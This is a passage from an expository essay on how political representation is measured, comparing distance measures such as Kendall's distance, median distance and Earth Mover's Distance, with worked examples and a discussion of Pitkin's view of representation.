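Kendall's distance would have been awkward here. Someone who names three problems out of ten leaves the other seven tied at the bottom. Two people who name the same three problems in opposite orders are at Kemeny distance 3 (tau-x 0.87), while two who name three entirely different problems are at distance 24 (tau-x -0.07). People with no priorities in common would therefore look unrelated instead of opposed, because both tie most of the list.

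In *As long as politicians continue to ignore the concerns of the public*, Reher (2015) reports that the link was stronger in older democracies and in countries with high governance scores, such as Sweden and the United Kingdom, and much weaker or absent in countries such as Romania and Lithuania. Reher suggests that people in newer democracies judge the system more by rights, institutions and economic benefits than by how well politicians represent them. Reher acknowledges that the surveys cover only one election, so they can't show whether politicians have moved away from the public over time.

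People's beliefs about their representatives also matter. *(Mis)perception of Party-voter Congruence and Satisfaction with Democracy* (Carroll, Liao and Tang, 2024) used repeated surveys of the same British voters and found that those who misjudged their party's position more also felt further from it. Voters who felt further away were less satisfied with democracy, even after the researchers allowed for how far away experts placed the party. So a correctly measured distance can't fully explain whether people feel represented.

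#### The choice of measure

A government can look close to its citizens by one measure and distant by another. Matt Golder and Jacek Stramski showed this in 2010 by comparing distance to the median citizen with measures that account for the spread of citizens' views. The table gives an invented example with five citizens in each country, on a scale from 0 (left) to 10 (right).

| | Country X | Country Y |
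|---|---|---|
| Citizens' positions | 4, 5, 5, 5, 6 | 0, 2, 5, 8, 10 |
| Government's position | 6 | 7 |
| Distance to the median citizen | 1 | 2 |
| Average distance to the citizens | 1.0 | 3.6 |
| Smallest average distance possible | 0.4 | 3.2 |
| Average distance as a multiple of the smallest possible | 2.5 | 1.1 |

X's government is closer than Y's to the median citizen and to its citizens on average. But Y's citizens are so divided that no government could be much closer to them, while X's government is two and a half times as far from its citizens as the best possible government would be.

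The same reversal happens with rankings. The person with ACBD is at distance 1 from the nine-person group's median and at an average distance of 1.78 from its members, when the best possible average is 1. In the group of eleven, where six people hold ABCD and five hold DCBA, an outsider with BDAC is at distance 3 from the median and from every member, when the best possible average is 2.73. The outsider is farther from the group on both measures, but the outsider's average distance is much closer to the best possible for that group.

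In *Measuring representation*, Louwerse and Andeweg connect the choice of measure to theories of democracy. If democracy means that policy should follow the majority, it makes sense to compare the median voter with the median politician. If it means that minorities should share in decisions, the whole spread of views in parliament should match the spread among voters.

The two comparisons can give very different results. In the Netherlands in 1971, voters for the three parties that later formed the Christian Democratic Appeal had an average position of 3.76 on a seven-point scale of views about abortion, and the parties' members of parliament had an average of 3.57. Judged by the averages, these voters were very well represented, but almost 45% of them chose one of the two extreme positions, and none of the members of parliament did.

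Louwerse and Andeweg describe several ways to compare distributions of views. One adds up the overlap at each point on the scale, which comes to 88.3% for Dutch voters and members of parliament in 2017. Another, the Earth Mover's Distance, is the average distance one group's views would have to move to match the other's. Clémençon and Irurozki's loss for a summary of a group's rankings is the same kind of measure, and the table applies it, with Kendall's distance, to the group of eleven.

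| Delegates | Average distance to match the group |
|---|---|
| One with ABCD and one with DCBA | 0.27 |
| All with ABCD | 2.73 |
| All with BDAC | 3 |

Two opposing delegates match the group almost perfectly, while unanimous delegates do badly even if they all hold the median ranking. For Louwerse and Andeweg, the weak point of the theory behind such measures is that a varied parliament eventually has to choose one policy, and nothing guarantees that its deliberations will find a good one.

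The choice of measure affects what researchers conclude about real institutions. Proportional electoral systems seem to do somewhat better than others when researchers compare voters with the whole parliament, but not when they compare voters with the government. Using a single scale also causes problems, because the party in the middle of parliament on the main issue is often not in the middle on the second issue. This was the case under 56.7% of 215 governments in 11 countries.

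Louwerse and Andeweg recommend measuring voters' and politicians' views separately, with the same questions, and checking that both groups understand the questions the same way. Estimating voters' views from the parties they vote for usually makes voters and politicians look closer than they are. Averages over all citizens can also hide unequal treatment. Studies find that politicians' positions are closer to those of more educated people, and that governments more often enact policies favoured by people with high incomes.

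### Resembling a group and acting for it

Under all these measures, a good representative is someone who resembles the group. In *The Concept of Representation* (1967), the political theorist Hanna Pitkin distinguished resembling a group from acting for it. A lawyer can act well for a client without sharing any of the client's opinions, and sharing them all is not enough to make someone a good lawyer.

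A ranking omits much of what makes someone a representative. A stranger who happens to rank the nine people's options ABCD has a perfect score, but the nine haven't authorised the stranger to speak for them. One of the two members who hold ABCD also has a perfect score, and would keep it after voting for D at the meeting, because the score depends on the ranking reported beforehand. To hold a delegate to account, the group needs to know what the delegate did and have some way to respond.

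Rankings also omit how strongly people feel. Four of the nine prefer B to A. If those four would lose their jobs under A, and the other five only slightly prefer A, the rankings and scores are the same as if everyone cared equally. The rankings also cover only A, B, C and D, the options someone chose to include. If that person left out an option that all nine would have put first, nobody's score would reflect it. Reher makes a similar point about politicians, who may share the public's view on every issue they debate and still neglect the issues people consider most urgent.

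A representative who does the job well may even move away from the group. In the liberal view of democracy that Louwerse and Andeweg describe, people expect their representatives to deliberate and sometimes to reach a better decision than the voters would have. A delegate who learns at the meeting that B is dangerous and moves it to last place will end up further from the median for a good reason.

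A score can be evidence about one part of representation, resemblance, without measuring all of it. Resemblance matters to people. In the studies that Louwerse and Andeweg review, voters who are closer to their party or government are more satisfied with democracy, whether researchers compare left–right positions, positions on several issues or priorities. Resemblance also helps predict what a delegate will do on a choice the group hasn't discussed.

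Such evidence is compatible with Pitkin's account, which allows representatives to use their own judgement but holds that they should not persistently go against the wishes of the people they represent without a good reason. A group can use a distance to decide when to ask for that reason, especially if it calculates the distance using the delegate's votes and not only a ranking reported in advance. A delegate who votes for C over B would have to explain the vote to eight colleagues, and one who votes for B over A would have to explain it to five.
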